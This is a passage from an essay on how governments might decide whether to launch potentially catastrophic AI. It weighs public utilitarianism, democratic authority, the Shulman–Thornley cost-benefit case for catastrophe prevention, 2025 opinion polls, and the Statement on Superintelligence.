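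Robert Goodin adopted the label and defended a version without the secrecy in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). He argues that the traits that make utilitarianism unattractive in private life are virtues in public office. For example, a father should care more for his own daughter than for a stranger's, but he would be corrupt if he favoured her as a minister. Officials also know little about particular people and a fair amount about averages. They have to make general, public rules, which leaves less room for the gruesome one-off sacrifices in philosophers' examples.

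Goodin's argument is a good defence of adding up benefits when a ministry sets speed limits. The ministry has records of thousands of crashes, and over a lifetime most people gain from a policy of saving the most lives. Launching a possibly lethal AI happens once, with no past record, and later decisions would never make up for the losses from a bad launch. The argument also supports impartiality, which average utilitarians and prioritarians accept too. But the argument gives officials no reason to count people who will exist only if the launch succeeds.

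### Authority without agreement

Perhaps a government can be entitled to act without the right theory of welfare if it decides by a fair procedure. Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano start from the fact that people disagree about justice and still need common laws. An equal vote gives each person's judgement the same weight, so someone who defies the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's. People who lose the vote therefore have a reason to comply even if they think the decision is wrong.

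David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone can't justify democratic authority, because a coin toss is also fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial. In his view, a jailer should carry out the sentence even if he suspects that the jury made a mistake, provided that trials are right more often than chance. No one knows whether elections would meet that standard on questions about the risk of extinction from AI.

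A majority's authority depends a good deal on the losing side being able to reverse the decision at a later vote. Voters could later lift a ban on AI, though some of the ban's opponents would have died by then, but nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone. That is a reason to make a launch harder to approve than a pause. Sweden does something similar for its constitution, which parliament can change only by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. Applying that rule to AI could delay a launch by up to four years, during which about 250 million people would die, including some whom a successful AI might have saved.

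People not yet born are a harder case. Every generation binds its successors through constitutions, dams and debts, but the successors can usually undo what they inherit. Extinction is irreversible, and future people have no vote on it. Giving them a spokesperson might help. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies but can't overrule them.

But it isn't obvious how such a spokesperson should vote on AI, because the vote depends on which future people they represent, and who counts is already in dispute. At a 25 per cent risk, someone who spoke for everyone who might ever live would vote to launch Jones's life-extending AI, because success would lead to a larger population. Someone who spoke only for the next generation, which is expected to be born with or without AI, might well vote against.

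### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose that democracies set catastrophe policy with the cost-benefit analysis they already use for roads and pollution. Both care a great deal about the long-run future, but they want governments to leave it mostly out of the calculation. Jones's 2025 paper also supports large spending without valuing future generations, but Shulman and Thornley start from the figures that American agencies use.

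They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

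They then list measures such as vaccine research, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million Americans = about 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
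- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the life-years saved go to Americans alive today, which comes to $517 billion.

So the package's benefits exceed its cost even if nobody else's interests are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are over $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

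The paper's figure of a 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement call. It depends on readers agreeing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand imagined worlds like ours. On the most cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves only some room for error. The package is also mainly aimed at pandemics. By the paper's own tally, AI safety and governance would account for up to $10 billion of the total cost of about $320 billion.

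A policy based on the enormous value of future generations would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley mention paying researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies and building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, all funded by cuts to pensions and medical care. No democratic government could sustain such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think none has the right to try.

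They also argue that the extra sacrifice would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and additional ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen gets loose and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it ends civilisation, for an overall risk of 1 per cent. Halving the first chance lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if wastewater monitoring has already halved the second.

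Cost-benefit analysis can still give future people something, because it can include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that help humanity recover from a disaster, the government should spend $1.65 billion a year on them. People who want the government to do more should persuade their fellow citizens. Shulman and Thornley reject defending cost-benefit analysis in public while lobbying for bigger sacrifices in private, so Williams's objection to Government House utilitarianism wouldn't apply to them.

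### Does this protect future people enough?

The protection depends on the generosity of people alive now. If they would pay nothing, future people get nothing beyond the side effects of policies that help the living. Discounting also shrinks the benefits that do count. At 3 per cent a year, saving a life a century from now is worth 5 per cent of saving one today, and at 7 per cent it is worth about a tenth of 1 per cent. A majority's refusal to pay doesn't show that it owes nothing, since majorities have often been stingy towards people without a vote.

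There are also many positions between cost-benefit analysis and extreme sacrifice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord points out that one can think human extinction would be terrible because we owe it to earlier generations to continue the project they handed us. Someone who thinks so might want considerably more protection than $5 a year buys, without wanting to abolish pensions. Shulman and Thornley can reply that such people are free to persuade others, which would raise the $5 figure. That reply is fair as long as there is enough time for persuasion to work.

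Launching AI raises a bigger problem than spending money, because the claim that ordinary analysis protects the future almost as well as a longtermist policy is about prevention budgets. An agency that weighed Jones's life-extending AI by its effects on living citizens would decide much as the planner who accepts a 21.6 per cent risk does. A planner who cared about the distant future and could wait would delay the launch for a tiny improvement in safety. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a longtermist policy. The two policies could therefore recommend similar budgets but launch dates decades apart.

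The value of a statistical life doesn't help at these levels of risk either, because it comes from what people pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000. At $11.8 million a life, a 10 per cent risk of death would be valued at $1.18 million per person, but there's no reason to expect a figure based on small risks to hold for such a large one.

Buchanan would have disliked this approach at least as much as Jones's. According to Econlib, he thought that costs are subjective and that much of cost-benefit analysis is therefore wrongheaded.

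### Whose interests governments count

Bostrom has defended his focus on existing people by observing that voters and governments decide on a far narrower basis. They give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, but also relatively little to living people in other countries. Total utilitarians count both groups, and person-affecting views count every living foreigner in full.

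The calculation by Shulman and Thornley shows how narrow the usual basis is. A 0.1-point reduction in the risk of losing five billion people saves five million lives in expectation. The 181,500 American lives that carry the argument are less than 4 per cent of them. (The paper does say that there is a case for counting the others.)

Governments aren't quite as short-sighted as this suggests. They regulate nuclear waste with centuries in mind and plan climate policy decades ahead. Few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy until they died. Bostrom claims only that "benefit current citizens" describes governments less badly than "benefit everyone who might ever live", which seems right.

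But the fact that governments do something doesn't entitle them to do it. A country that spends its taxes on its own citizens' safety has little effect on foreigners, but if it approves an AI that might kill everyone, it risks their lives too. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave 96 per cent of the people at risk without a say. Whether other states could agree on a joint decision is a separate problem.

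### What the public says

Polls from 2025 show strong support for going slower, at least when the question mentions safety:

| Poll | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 60% would outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" AI; 9% trust technology executives to act in the public interest on regulation |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% want rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower; 9% want the fastest development even with fewer rules |
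| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% say superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built; 5% favour fast, unregulated development |

Two of the three sponsors campaign against superhuman AI, and the wording of their questions favors their position. Respondents can say that a machine should be proven safe first without giving anything up. The Gallup question is better because either answer means giving something up, and its sponsor, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, has no obvious interest in finding support for delay.

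We can't infer the public's risk cutoff from these findings, because none of the questions asked people whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction in return for faster growth or longer lives, which is the planner's trade. Someone who wants AI proven safe might accept a 1 per cent risk to cure their own cancer, or might refuse even a one-in-a-million risk. If a survey did include numbers, the answers would probably still be fragile. In the British experiments on extinction described earlier, a reminder about the long-term future shifted the results a lot.

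It would be hard to find one government that the public widely trusts to act as the planner. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Americans were split on their own country, with 44 per cent trusting it to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent not. In the Gallup poll, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

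Polls show how far a launch would be from meeting a demanding rule, though they can't authorise anything, since people answer them in seconds and aren't bound by the result. Even if everyone outside the 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll favoured building superhuman AI now, support would be 36 per cent, less than half of Wicksell's three-quarters threshold.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

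The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

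The two conditions would tightly constrain Jones's planner. A launch with a 29 per cent risk, or even 5 per cent, could hardly count as safe by scientific consensus, however large the expected sum of welfare. An enthusiastic public couldn't vote it through either, because buy-in isn't enough by itself. The statement also settles the question Wicksell's thresholds leave open, since superintelligence stays banned unless both conditions are met.

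The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how strong "strong" is, or who would certify the result. Either a referendum in one country or a seven-eighths majority of humanity would fit the wording. A text that both Bannon and Rice could sign was unlikely to specify voting thresholds, but a government couldn't enforce it as written.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He also objected to its safety condition, because scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without building and testing something close to it. A ban would therefore need an approved place to do that work, and he argued that the likely result would be a single officially sanctioned project with a dangerous concentration of power.

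Supporters can answer part of this by pointing out that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, which a ban could allow. But if the last step does require building the stronger system, somebody has to decide when the evidence from weaker ones is good enough to go ahead, and the public would then be voting on a risk again.
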